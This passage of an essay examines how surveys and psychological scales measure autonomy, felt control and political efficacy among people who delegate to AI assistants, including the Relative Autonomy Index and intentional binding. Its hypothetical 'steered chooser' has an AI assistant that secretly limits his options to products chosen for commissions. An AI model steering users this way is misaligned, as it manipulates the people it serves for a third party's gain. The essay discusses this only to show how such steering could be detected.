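The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of having an "athletic" picture of people, in which life goes well only if they actively choose most of what happens to them. Pettit replies that Sen's theory does not imply this, because people can be free through the efforts of others as long as their own preferences are decisive. By that standard, a society in which faithful AI systems ran most errands could be freer than ours. Alkire cites the psychologist Albert Bandura, who uses the term "proxy agency" for getting people with expertise or influence to act on one's behalf. Bandura notes that people do this partly to spare themselves the work of acquiring skills and the stress of responsibility.

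Wall objects to a life in which a person's preferences are satisfied but the person has no control. The objection rests on an intuition that someone who would happily live such a life need not share.

A more persuasive argument is that people often discover what they want by choosing, living with the result and choosing again, whereas Pettit takes "would have chosen" to refer to a disposition the person has now. After five years of planned dinners, Ana may have few preferences about food apart from those her assistant's menus have given her. Her preferences would then be easy to match, and a perfect match would mean much less than it did in the first month. If so, people need some direct control to keep their effective freedom worth having.

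How much direct control a person needs surely depends on the decision. Nobody needs to think deeply about energy tariffs, and comparing them takes time from other things. Choices about work, friendship or bringing up children are different, because people form many of their goals while making them. American adults surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues made a similar distinction, but this is evidence of what people prefer and can't settle what is good for them. It makes sense to record direct control and effective freedom separately for each area of life, so that readers who weigh them differently can use the same data.

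### What the five test people would record

A researcher could ask all five people whether they can get the results they would choose and whether they could make the decisions themselves if they wished.

A woman may want to rent a flat but find that no letting agent will accept her. Asking who in her household decides where to live would not reveal her lack of freedom, because she makes that decision. Counting advertised flats would not reveal it either. A researcher would have to count the flats whose agents would accept her.

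The willing delegator has little direct control over her bills but a great deal of effective freedom. As she says, she could take over tomorrow. She also overruled the assistant in March, which is some evidence that her preferences are decisive. The measure correctly records no loss of freedom.

The dependent delegator would probably give the same answers she does, since he likes the results and can cancel whenever he wants. The week without service showed that he is wrong about what he could do. He also does not meet Pettit's conditions, because he relies on the provider's goodwill and might not notice if the assistant began to serve him badly. The survey would not detect any of this unless somebody tested him.

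A shopper whose AI assistant steers him by showing him only a few products would report complete freedom. A researcher could count the products on his screen, but the count would be just as low for a shopper whose assistant had honestly picked the best three. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to compare what each shopper buys with what he would choose from the full range.

The nominal decider would truthfully answer yes to both questions, since she could get what she wants and could do it all herself. Her answers wouldn't show that she approves requests without weighing them, so the researcher would still have to plant errors in some requests to find out.

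## Acting from one's own reasons: the Relative Autonomy Index

Ana leaves her dinners to an assistant so that she can paint, and a neighbour does the same because his wife gets angry when he chooses the food. Both would give the same answer if asked who plans their meals. The Relative Autonomy Index, which Ibrahim and Alkire included in their shortlist, can distinguish them because it is based on why people act as they do.

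The index comes from self-determination theory, an account of motivation developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. *Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the theory's scale of motives with reasons for exercising. People who exercise because their partner will otherwise be upset have an external motive, a category that also covers rewards, punishments and force of circumstances. People who exercise so that friends won't think badly of them have an introjected motive, a wish to avoid blame or win approval. People with an identified motive personally value the goal, so they may run for their health even if they find running dull. The last two motives on the scale are integrated (exercising because it fits one's whole system of values) and intrinsic (exercising for enjoyment). Ryan and Deci class external and introjected motives as relatively controlled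 and the rest as relatively autonomous.

Autonomy in this sense means endorsing what one does, with or without help. In *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*, Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016) note that people may autonomously defer to others when they have no interest in deciding or think the others are better informed.

### Turning three answers into a score

For the Bangladesh survey that Vaz and colleagues analysed, interviewers asked about one area of life at a time, such as growing crops or dealing with a serious health problem. People rated how far they acted to avoid punishment or gain a reward (external), to avoid blame or be well spoken of (introjected), and from their own values or interests (autonomous). The index is a weighted sum of the three ratings:

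RAI = (−2 × external) − (1 × introjected) + (3 × autonomous)

The survey numbered the answers from 1, "never true", to 4, "always true". Numbering them from 0 to 3 makes the arithmetic easier and leaves the index unchanged, because the weights add up to zero. Scores run from −9 to +9.

Suppose a man cycles to work. His employer pays a small cycling bonus and he quite likes his colleagues to think he is fit, so he rates the external and introjected motives at 1 each. Valuing the exercise is always a reason he cycles, so he rates that motive at 3. His index is (−2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (3 × 3) = +6.

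*Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2015) gives the opposite example of Miriam, who works in a factory for the salary and to please her family, and finds the job dangerous and boring. Her ratings of 3, 2 and 0 give a Relative Autonomy Index of −8.

Suppose a man eats whatever an AI meal planner chooses "because I think it is right". His reason closely matches an item in the Chad questionnaire, as listed by EMERGE, an online collection of empowerment measures: "Because I personally think it is the right thing to do". He feels no pressure or guilt, so his ratings are 0, 0 and 3, and he scores +9, the maximum. His sister plans every meal herself, largely out of guilt about her weight. Her ratings are 0, 3 and 2, so she scores only +3. He scores higher even though she makes all the decisions about her food and he makes none about his.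 A self-determination theorist could accept this result, since she is the one acting under pressure.

### Testing the questions

Researchers have tested the index mainly as a measure of women's empowerment in poorer countries. They often use factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer similarly. If the theory is right, questions about the same motive should form a group, and external and autonomous motives should be the least closely related because they are furthest apart on the scale.

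The Bangladesh data came from 5,500 rural households and covered 13 areas of life. In the four areas related to crops, the answers formed the three expected groups. In the Chad survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men, the answers formed at most two groups, controlled and autonomous. Vaz and colleagues therefore also calculated a simpler index for Chad, with weights of −3 and +3, and it ranked people almost exactly as the original did (correlations of 0.95 or more). Distinguishing external from introjected motives seems to have added very little in Chad.

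The expected order of motives held for Bangladeshi men but not for women. In five areas of work, women's external motives were more closely related to their autonomous motives than to their introjected ones. This could be harmless, since a woman may need the money from a job and also value the work. But she may also have come to accept others' expectations as her own.

Gram and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in rural Nepal. In their first factor analysis, of 511 married women, the answers formed two groups, external pressure and internal motivation, which correlated at 0.64. Women who reported more pressure also tended to report more reasons of their own, although the index subtracts one from the other as if they were opposites. Some women may be more motivated in general, or those under pressure may feel obliged to tell an interviewer that they like their duties. The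 pressure may also have shaped what the women want, which Gram and colleagues call "internalized oppression". They could not tell from the survey which explanation was right, and they recommend reporting the two scores separately.

They also asked seven women to explain their answers aloud. One strongly disagreed that she stayed at home to avoid getting into trouble, then explained that her parents would scold her if she went out to work. None of the women knew the word the translators had used for "valuable". The interviewers could translate "enjoy" with a local word that suggests fun, which offended women when applied to their work, or with one that suggests general goodness, which they readily accepted. A translator's choice of word could therefore move a woman's autonomous rating from one end of the scale to the other.

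After these interviews, the team replaced the four-point scale with yes-or-no questions and dropped the confusing items. The two-group structure fitted data from a second sample of 509 women adequately, though less well for work outside the home.

The item about acting for a "reward or benefit" could cause particular trouble with AI users. It is meant to measure external motives, but in Chad and Nepal the answers often correlated with those about people's own reasons. Ana might count saving an hour a day as a reward and rate the external motive at 3. Her index would then be +3 instead of +9, though nobody is pressuring her.

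### What the index adds to other measures

In Bangladesh, the index was almost unrelated to education, with correlations of no more than 0.08. Its average correlation with income was 0.16 for men and 0.07 for women. It was only weakly related to whether people made a decision or felt that they could. In Chad, it had no significant relationship with how people rated their own agency on a ladder scale.

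Vaz and colleagues conclude that the index contains information the usual measures miss. Its weak correlations with those measures can't establish this by themselves, because careless or confused answers would also produce them. Data from Bangladesh give the conclusion some support, since people with higher scores there tended to be more satisfied with their decisions in the same area of life (average correlations of 0.38 for men and 0.32 for women).

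A newer study found much stronger links with the usual measures. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026), in *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, adapted the index for middle-class married women in Delhi, adding topics such as living with in-laws and asking permission to go out. They interviewed 600 women in 2018 and revisited 200 to check whether their answers were stable. The overall index correlated at 0.44 with education and 0.54 with decision-making power.

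Education may matter more to women's autonomy in well-off city households, but the scoring could explain part of the difference. The Delhi weights are −3, −2 and +3, which add up to −2 rather than zero. On the study's five-point scale, a woman who strongly agrees with everything scores −10 and one who strongly disagrees with everything scores −2, whereas the original weights would give both zero. In Nepal, less educated women tended to agree more with both kinds of reason. If the same was true in Delhi, the weights alone would have produced some of the link with education.

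### Studies of people who use AI

Most research that applies self-determination theory to AI users measures whether they feel autonomous rather than why they do a particular thing. *Satisfied and Secured*, a psychology paper on the environment, gives examples from a standard 24-item questionnaire, including "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake".

*Generative AI and student motivation* (Pan, Abuhassna and Jiang, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 25 took place in China and 34 in higher education, and most relied on questionnaires. Pan and colleagues warn that students' use of AI for activities that researchers class as autonomous, such as searching for information, doesn't show that the students felt more autonomous.

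It is hard to isolate the effect of AI with a general questionnaire. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Learning Engagement Among Medical Undergraduates* (2026) used a 21-item scale and acknowledges that the scale measures satisfaction with life in general, so a student's autonomy score could reflect parents or exams as much as a chatbot.

Maska, Vlachopanou and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the AIM–N*, wrote questions specifically about AI and surveyed 904 students, mostly in Greece, between April and June 2025. Students who used AI more were more likely to think AI made their coursework redundant (a coefficient of about 0.30) and reported slightly more controlled motivation (0.21). The study surveyed students only once, so AI use may have increased the pressure they felt, or pressure may have led them to use AI.

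One of its items asks students whether they want AI "to support, not replace" their own learning, and counts agreement as a sign of autonomous motivation. This builds independence into the measure, which Ryan and Deci's definition of autonomy does not require, though it may be good educational advice. A student who has thought it over and happily lets AI format every bibliography could lose points for delegating.

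Other studies suggest that using AI can satisfy and frustrate people at the same time. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students said chatbots mostly relieved their feelings of incompetence, and reported more moderate gains in autonomy. Between two rounds of interviews, university teachers in *From Adoption to Continuance* went from partial satisfaction and substantial frustration to high satisfaction and moderate frustration. An index that subtracts one kind of experience from another would hide that combination, much as it did in Nepal.

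### Who chose, and where the reasons came from

The index shows why people think they act, but not who made the choice, so it is hard to interpret when someone delegates. In a note to the Nepal study, Gram and Morrison imagine a wife who stays out of work because her husband wants her to, having decided after careful reflection that she wants to make him happy. The index is ambiguous here because her reason is external if the question is about the job, but her own if it is about letting him decide.

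A shopper could be equally unsure what reason to give for a kettle that her AI assistant picked. The Chad questionnaire counts "that is what other people tell me to do" as an external reason, but some women in Nepal didn't count their own families as "other people", and the shopper may not count an assistant either.

Delegation can also remove people from the data. The Bangladesh survey asked people about their motives only in areas where they made decisions. Suppose five people score +7 for managing their money and five score +1, for an average of +4. If the five low scorers hand all their money decisions to an AI assistant and interviewers stop asking them about their motives, the average rises to +7, though nobody has become more autonomous.

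The Chad survey partly avoided this problem by also asking people why they did *not* make major purchases or have a job. Similar questions would suit people who no longer plan their meals or pay their own bills. But more people left these questions unanswered, and Vaz and colleagues suggest that some may never have consciously sought the situation they were in. Someone who drifted into relying on an assistant might also find it hard to give a reason.

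The index also doesn't show how people came by their reasons. The man with the meal planner scores +9 whether he worked out his views on food over many years or picked them up from the planner's notes about protein. One woman in Delhi said that she didn't need permission for anything because she did nothing that made her husband uncomfortable. She might well report no pressure.

Defenders of the index can reply that endorsement is what matters. Everyone gets their values from somewhere, and a researcher who lowers a contented man's score has to replace his values with somebody else's. But this is a better defence of the theory than of the questionnaire. In the theory, integrated motives reflect values a person has "fully considered", which is close to the reflective endorsement Dworkin requires. The survey questions combine these motives with merely identified ones, so a man who has thought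 hard about his diet and a man who has never questioned the app can both answer "always true".

### Scores for the five test people

These are plausible answers from the five imagined people, on the 0 to 3 numbering.

| Person | Action the interviewer asks about | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing delegator | Letting the assistant pay the bills | 0 | 0 | 3 | +9 |
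| Dependent delegator | Letting the assistant pay the bills | 0 | 0 | 3 | +9 |
| Nominal decider | Approving requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered chooser | Choosing what to buy | 0 | 0 | 3 | +9 |
| Excluded person | Applying for flats | 1 | 0 | 3 | +7 |

The willing delegator's score is right. The dependent delegator gets the same score because he likes the arrangement just as much, and no question about his motives would show that he can't manage without it. The steered chooser does shop for his own reasons, but he doesn't know that commissions decide which three products he sees.

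The excluded person loses two points because her lease is ending and she has to move, which has nothing to do with the software. The letting agents reject her application, so no question about her own actions would cover the rejection.

The index works best for the nominal decider, provided the interviewer asks about her approvals. She has almost no reason for giving them, which resembles what Ryan and Deci call amotivation, or going through the motions. If the interviewer instead asked why she uses the assistant, she could score +9. Even when the question is about approvals, her score of zero is ambiguous, because a person with strong reasons of all three kinds would also score zero.

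She might notice for herself that something is missing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece with AI. When the AI led and people mostly confirmed or rejected its output, they were less satisfied, the writing was worse, and they saved hardly any time. This finding may not carry over to a dentist appointment, which people may care about less than a story they are writing.

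## Feeling in control: sense-of-agency scales and life-control questions

Researchers who use the Relative Autonomy Index ask people why they act, and assume that people know which actions and results are their own, but people are sometimes wrong about that. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects the "sense of agency". The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes this feeling from actually causing them, because either can occur without the other. Some patients with frontal lobe damage have an "anarchic hand" that moves towards nearby objects. Their own brain moves the hand, but they experience its movements as involuntary. More rarely, people with psychosis feel that their thoughts control events they have no influence on.

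Healthy people can make such mistakes too. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. The participants felt some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly if they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance.

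Ana could make both errors in one evening. She might feel that she wrote a warm reply to her aunt when the assistant wrote it and she only tapped "send". She might also feel that she had no part in choosing the week's menu, although she set the budget and ruled out red meat.

### The Sense of Agency Scale

Most experimenters ask about control over a single event, such as a tone or a moving dot. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, measured how much control people believe they have in general. They gave 36 statements to 236 people from a student pool at the University of Haifa and kept 13 of them. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is "I am in full control of what I do", and another compares taking action to being a remote-controlled robot.

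In a factor analysis, two factors fitted the answers better than the single belief the team had expected. Positive agency is the feeling of controlling one's body, mind and surroundings, while negative agency is closer to helplessness. The two correlated at only −0.39, so some people score fairly high on both. The team then dropped two statements that fitted both factors, and the correlation was almost the same (−0.38) in a second sample, of 408 Israeli adults.

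When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores correlated with their first scores at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. This is good evidence that the scale is reliable, but it can't show whether the scale would detect a loss of agency.

Translated versions of the scale do not fully match the original. Hurault, Broc and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, found the same two factors among 517 French speakers but kept only seven statements. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (2023) kept eleven and also found two factors. It lists reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.53 for the French version, against 0.80 and 0.75 for the Hebrew one. Tapal and colleagues advise against using the English wording until someone has validated it.

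Many of the statements concern things that an AI assistant doesn't affect, such as whether one's body moves automatically. Ana could hand over every bill and menu and still answer these as before. Her answers to two others might change. One is about planning one's behaviour from beginning to end. A person who delegates willingly could honestly disagree with it, so her score would fall even though she had lost nothing. The other is about being an instrument in the hands of "somebody or something else", and a warehouse worker who follows software all day might agree with it. Hurault and colleagues dropped both statements from the French version.

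### Locus of control and self-efficacy

Two older ideas are easy to confuse with the sense of agency. Locus of control, from the psychologist Julian Rotter, is how much people think what happens to them depends on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. Self-efficacy, from Albert Bandura, is a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a goal requires.

Vaz (2024), in *Voice and Agency in the Measurement of Poverty*, treats locus of control, self-efficacy and sense of agency as links between a person, a means and an end. Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to mend the boiler. Her locus of control concerns whether a firm letter would get it mended (means and end). Her self-efficacy concerns whether she could write one (person and means). Her sense of agency, as Vaz uses the term, concerns whether she can get the boiler mended (person and end). If an AI assistant writes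 good letters for her, she may feel more able to get repairs done but less able to write a letter, and both beliefs may be correct.

Tapal and colleagues define sense of agency more narrowly. They tried to exclude success in getting what one wants, and their results suggest they partly succeeded. Belief that outside forces determine outcomes correlated at −0.35 with positive agency and 0.33 with negative agency. Two scales with a correlation of 0.35 share only about 12 percent of their variation (0.35²). Correlations with the three parts of general self-efficacy ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 in size. Negative agency also predicted obsessive-compulsive symptoms, at 0.35, after the team controlled for depression, self-efficacy and locus of control.

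Self-efficacy comes closest to what people lose when they come to depend on an AI to which they delegate, and Vaz recommends it for poverty surveys partly because it needs few questions. The wording would need care for AI users. A man whose assistant manages his household's bills could truthfully agree that "I can manage my household's bills," so "I could manage my household's bills for a month without the assistant" would better measure his confidence in his own ability.

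### Intentional binding

People seldom wonder whether they caused something, and asking them can sound odd when the answer is obvious. So psychologists have looked for signs of the feeling of control that don't require asking about it. The most widely used is intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are.

In the original experiment, published by Patrick Haggard and colleagues in 2002, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key when they chose. A tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key, and in others where it had been when they heard the tone. For comparison, they also pressed the key without causing a tone and heard tones without pressing the key. If a participant places the press 15 milliseconds later than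 in the comparison trials and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the perceived interval shrinks from 250 to 190 milliseconds, so the binding is 60 milliseconds. Many later experimenters have simply asked people to estimate the interval.

The usual explanation for the feeling of control is that the brain predicts the result of each movement it commands and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the person feels responsible for the result. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) pooled 75 published studies and found that the perceived time of actions shifted modestly and the perceived time of outcomes shifted a lot. Both shifts, together called binding, depended on how voluntary the action was, which supports using binding as a measure of agency.

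Critics reply that people may perceive any two events as closer in time if they think one caused the other, whoever acted. In 2019 Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. The perceived interval shrank as much when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated intervals that averaged 467 milliseconds. The estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when participants pressed the button, 335 when they watched the hand and 308 when the button moved alone. This supports the original theory, but other experimenters have compared voluntary movements with equally predictable passive ones and found no more binding for the voluntary ones.

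Whoever is right, binding is a poor measure of any one person's agency. A conference abstract, also titled *Intentional binding*, re-examined the individual results behind two normal-looking group averages. It found that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in the other showed a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome. Binding can also fall for reasons unrelated to losing control. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) found that under some conditions it fell as people learned when to act.

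Two studies from 2026 add to these doubts. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, binding matched people's own ratings of agency when the effect came 200 milliseconds after the action, but not when it came after 400 or 600. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. It is also unclear what interval a researcher would measure when Ana approves a shopping list on Sunday and the groceries arrive on Tuesday.

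### What happens when a machine does part of the work

Experiments on automation and felt control began with aviation. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people on a flight simulator with four levels of autopilot. At the lowest level, participants chose a new heading to avoid another aircraft, entered it and engaged it. At the highest, they only watched. With each step up in automation, participants rated their own part in avoiding the collision lower, and their intentional binding weakened.

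Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that people can feel more in control when a computer does part of a task. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Unknown to them, the computer removed a fixed percentage of their error. At 90 percent, for example, a participant who strayed 50 pixels from the centre saw the cursor stray by five. Participants felt more in control with 33 percent of the error removed than with no help. With 90 percent removed, they felt about as much in control as with no help, and their ratings dropped below that level only at 95 percent.

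The people in the flight simulator no longer did whole steps of the task, whereas Ueda's participants were always moving the joystick and could credit the improvement to their own skill. The assistance doesn't seem to need to be hidden, since Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more control with assistance even when they knew about it.

In one experiment in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that students felt less in control of a game as a computer took over more of it. The students earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen and lost it if the balloon burst. All 43 could always stop the inflation, but the computer's role in starting it varied. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings of control were 5.12 when they chose both the key and the moment, 4.58 when the computer chose the key, 4.10 when it also chose the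 moment, and 3.77 when the computer started the inflation without them.

In another experiment, 51 students always started the balloon themselves and sometimes received a warning when it was about half full. Felt control averaged 3.46 when the warning appeared in 20 percent of rounds, 3.72 at 50 percent and 3.91 at 80 percent. The students also inflated the balloon further when warnings were more reliable. They had the same two keys throughout, so their direct control did not change. But a warning at the halfway point let them judge roughly how far they could go, so they could get more of what they wanted. Their higher ratings may have been quite accurate about their effective freedom.

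Chen and Zhang note that an earlier study found the reverse, with operators feeling more in control when an assistance system was less reliable. The earlier system gave false alarms, while Chen and Zhang's failed to give warnings when it should have. False alarms may keep people alert and involved, so reliability probably has no single effect on how in control people feel.

People's sense of agency when using a robot depends partly on who controls it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), ratings on all four questions about agency fell as the robot became more autonomous. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. They felt less agency when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when it acted autonomously, and they cared more about keeping their agency when a task seemed risky. The sample was small, young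 and mostly female, but the finding about third parties fits Pettit's concern about depending on someone else's goodwill.

### Giving an instruction

Didion and colleagues studied a situation closer to using an assistant, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In the main experiment, run online with 50 people, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way, winning or losing points. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

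Participants judged the interval between their keypress and the voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, a sign of binding. They showed no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when asked how much they had caused the movement, most gave high ratings if they had chosen the direction and low ratings if they had only pressed the space bar. The ratings for random moves were low whether the move won or lost points, so people weren't simply taking credit for success.

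The absence of binding should be interpreted with some caution, because neither the voice nor the movement was the participant's own action. The ratings are more useful, and suggest that Ana would feel responsible for Friday's dinner if she had asked for salmon, but much less so if she had asked the assistant to sort out the week. Didion and colleagues want designers to prompt people to reflect on their part in a result, since designers can't rely on an automatic sense of agency. Survey researchers should ask about particular results and record how specific the person's instruction was.

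### Feeling more capable with a chatbot

These experiments lasted minutes. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, looked at chatbot use in ordinary life. Between April and July 2025, they used diaries, home visits and interviews to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all recruited as daily users. They were interested in a broad feeling of being able to shape one's life rather than control over a single action.

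The gain people reported most often was a stronger sense of their own agency. A Singaporean woman credited AI with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. An American business owner said AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80. She kept using a chatbot even after it failed to produce a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. Errors seldom put people off if they felt AI had made them more capable.

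People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains in feeling in control. One woman who had lost a parent and drifted from her friends called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". A young man in Singapore who had long felt in charge of his life, which he credited to his upbringing, reported no gain. A high score after adopting AI may therefore partly reflect how little control a person felt before.

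Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived, and several participants shared the worry. One man who was delighted with AI's help in data analysis noticed that he wanted to ask it to do a simple sum. Few participants felt more able to influence employers, government or technology. The study did not test anyone's skills, and because it recruited daily users, it would have missed people who had tried chatbots and given up. Still, it shows that felt agency can rise while people doubt whether their abilities are keeping up.

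### One question about a whole life

Two international surveys each ask one question about control. The World Values Survey asks people how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). The Gallup World Poll asks whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Answers to Gallup's question depend partly on expectations, because a person who has little freedom can still be satisfied if they expect little.

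Ana's eight out of ten was an answer of the first kind. Suppose she rates her control over each of ten areas of her life at eight, and gives the average when asked about her life as a whole. If her rating for money then falls to three, the average falls only to 7.5, which she may well round up to eight. A small improvement elsewhere, such as more free evenings, would hide the loss completely. Real people probably don't calculate an average. They may think first of their health, job or family, in which case household bills would count for even less.

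Answers also respond to forces much larger than AI. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that feelings of free choice had risen in most of the countries they could track from 1981, and linked the rise to economic development, democratisation and growing tolerance. The World Values Survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, almost entirely before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, so it can serve as a baseline. But any change since then would also reflect inflation, wars and elections.

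A yes-or-no question makes a small effect even harder to see. Suppose 80 percent of a country's adults are satisfied with their freedom, a fifth of all adults come to rely heavily on AI, and one in twenty of the heavy users becomes dissatisfied as a result. The national figure would fall by one percentage point. With 1,000 interviews a year, chance alone can easily move the survey result by two points.

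A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that nobody is losing agency. A steep fall would be worth investigating, especially if it were concentrated among heavy AI users, but people who already felt powerless might have turned to AI for help. Interviewing the same people before and after they adopt an assistant would better show whether the powerlessness or the AI use came first, though their standards for rating control may also change. Asking separately about control over money, work and health would also help.

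### How the five test people would answer

The willing delegator would correctly say that she has a great deal of control over her life. Her score on the Sense of Agency Scale might be slightly lower if she took the statement about planning all her behaviour literally.

The dependent delegator would give an equally high rating, except perhaps during the week when his service failed. He might have answered three that week and gone back to eight once the service was restored, even though his ability to manage bills hadn't changed. If asked before the failure whether he could cope alone for a month, he would probably have said yes, but the failure might have shown him that he couldn't.

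Questions about life in general would miss the nominal decider. She taps "approve" thirty times a day and something happens each time, so she may feel effective. She might answer differently if asked how much she caused her insurance to renew at a particular price, because, like the people who pressed the space bar, she triggered an outcome she didn't choose.

The steered chooser would report full control over his shopping. He did pick the product, but he is wrong about how it came to be in front of him. A quick, tidy list of three products might even make him feel more in control than a page of several hundred, and asking him how in control he feels would not reveal the commission.

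The excluded person is the only one likely to report a loss. She controls her own actions as well as before, so her score on the Sense of Agency Scale might barely change. But after twenty rejections she may well rate her control over her life at four and say that finding a flat is a matter of luck. An interviewer would learn that something was wrong, but the applicant might blame high rents, since nobody has told her that software is rejecting her applications.

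## Political efficacy: feeling able to influence public decisions

Political efficacy is the belief that one can try to influence public decisions and that trying might work. Unlike a general feeling of control, it concerns decisions that nobody makes alone. The excluded person, for example, may put her twenty rejections down to luck but still believe that she can write to a councillor, sign a petition, or vote for a party that promises to regulate letting agents, and that this might change how they work.

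The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, first included questions about political efficacy in 1952, according to GESIS, a German social science institute. Angus Campbell and colleagues, who wanted to explain why some people vote and others don't, treated it as a single feeling. In 1974 George Balch found two kinds, internal efficacy, which is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it, and external efficacy, which is the belief that politicians and institutions respond to what people want.

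GESIS publishes a four-item scale with two statements on internal efficacy and two on external efficacy. One internal item is "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues", and one external item is "Politicians care about what ordinary people think". People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and researchers average the internal and external items separately. A dissident in a dictatorship might score 5 for internal efficacy and 1 for external efficacy.

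The best-known scale of internal efficacy dates from the 1988 National Election Study. Respondents say how strongly they agree that they are well qualified to take part in politics, understand the main issues, could do as good a job in public office as most people, and are well informed compared with others. Scores run from 0 to 16 (EMERGE). In *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) found that answers to the four items were closely correlated and measured something distinct from external efficacy and trust in government.

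The best source for current levels is the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), which reports a 2025 survey in 33 member countries. On average, 31 percent of people were confident that their political system allows "people like you to have a say" in what government does, and Switzerland was the only country with a majority (65 percent). Four in ten were confident in their own ability to take part in politics. Yet 68 percent thought voting has a moderate or significant influence. When asked what stops people like them from having a say, 40 percent chose the answer that elected officials don't care what they want.

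### Why Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans

Comparisons like these assume that people mean the same thing by "a say". King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. In 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office and China had only limited local elections.

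The same people also used the same five answers to rate five imaginary characters, all of whom lack clean drinking water. King and colleagues call the short descriptions of these characters anchoring vignettes, because each character's situation is fixed and gives every respondent the same point of comparison.

| Character | Situation | Estimated level of say |
|---|---|---|
| Alison | Backs an opposition candidate who promises clean water and looks likely to win | 1.28 |
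| Imelda | Collects signatures for a petition to all the parties | 1.20 |
| Jane | Thinks it futile to vote for the opposition, since the government is certain to win | 0.85 |
| Toshiro | Has local leaders who could help but put industrial development first | 0.80 |
| Moses | Can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence | 0.62 |

The simplest correction ignores the words people chose and records only where they ranked themselves among the characters. Suppose a Chinese man says he has "some say" but gives Moses "a lot", while a Mexican woman says she has "little say" but gives Moses "no say at all" and Jane "some". The man reports more say than the woman does, but he ranks himself below Moses, and she ranks herself between Moses and Jane. In the real data, 40 percent of Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, and the corrected ranking put Mexico ahead of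 China.

King and colleagues also built a statistical model. It treats a person's perceived say as their actual say plus random error, and assumes that they give a particular answer when this perceived level falls between two thresholds:

answer = k if threshold(k − 1) < perceived say < threshold(k)

An ordinary model, which uses the same thresholds for everyone, put China 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico in political efficacy after adjusting for age, sex and education. The new model uses the vignette ratings to estimate thresholds that can differ between groups, and it put China 0.36 standard deviations below Mexico. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was about one standard deviation lower in China, which means many Chinese respondents answered "little say" where Mexicans would have answered "no say".

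The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters, and that they all understand the stories in the same way. The first assumption fails if someone requires more influence to rate herself as having "some say" than to rate Moses that way. The second fails if one group thinks of elections and another thinks of personal connections.

Nobody has an objective test of how much political say people have, so King and colleagues also tried the method on eyesight in China and Slovakia, where they could check the results against an eye chart. Chinese respondents did clearly worse on the chart, but raw self-ratings barely differed between the countries. Adjusting the ratings with the vignettes put the countries in the same order as the chart did. This is good evidence for the method, although it is easier to describe someone's eyesight than their influence.

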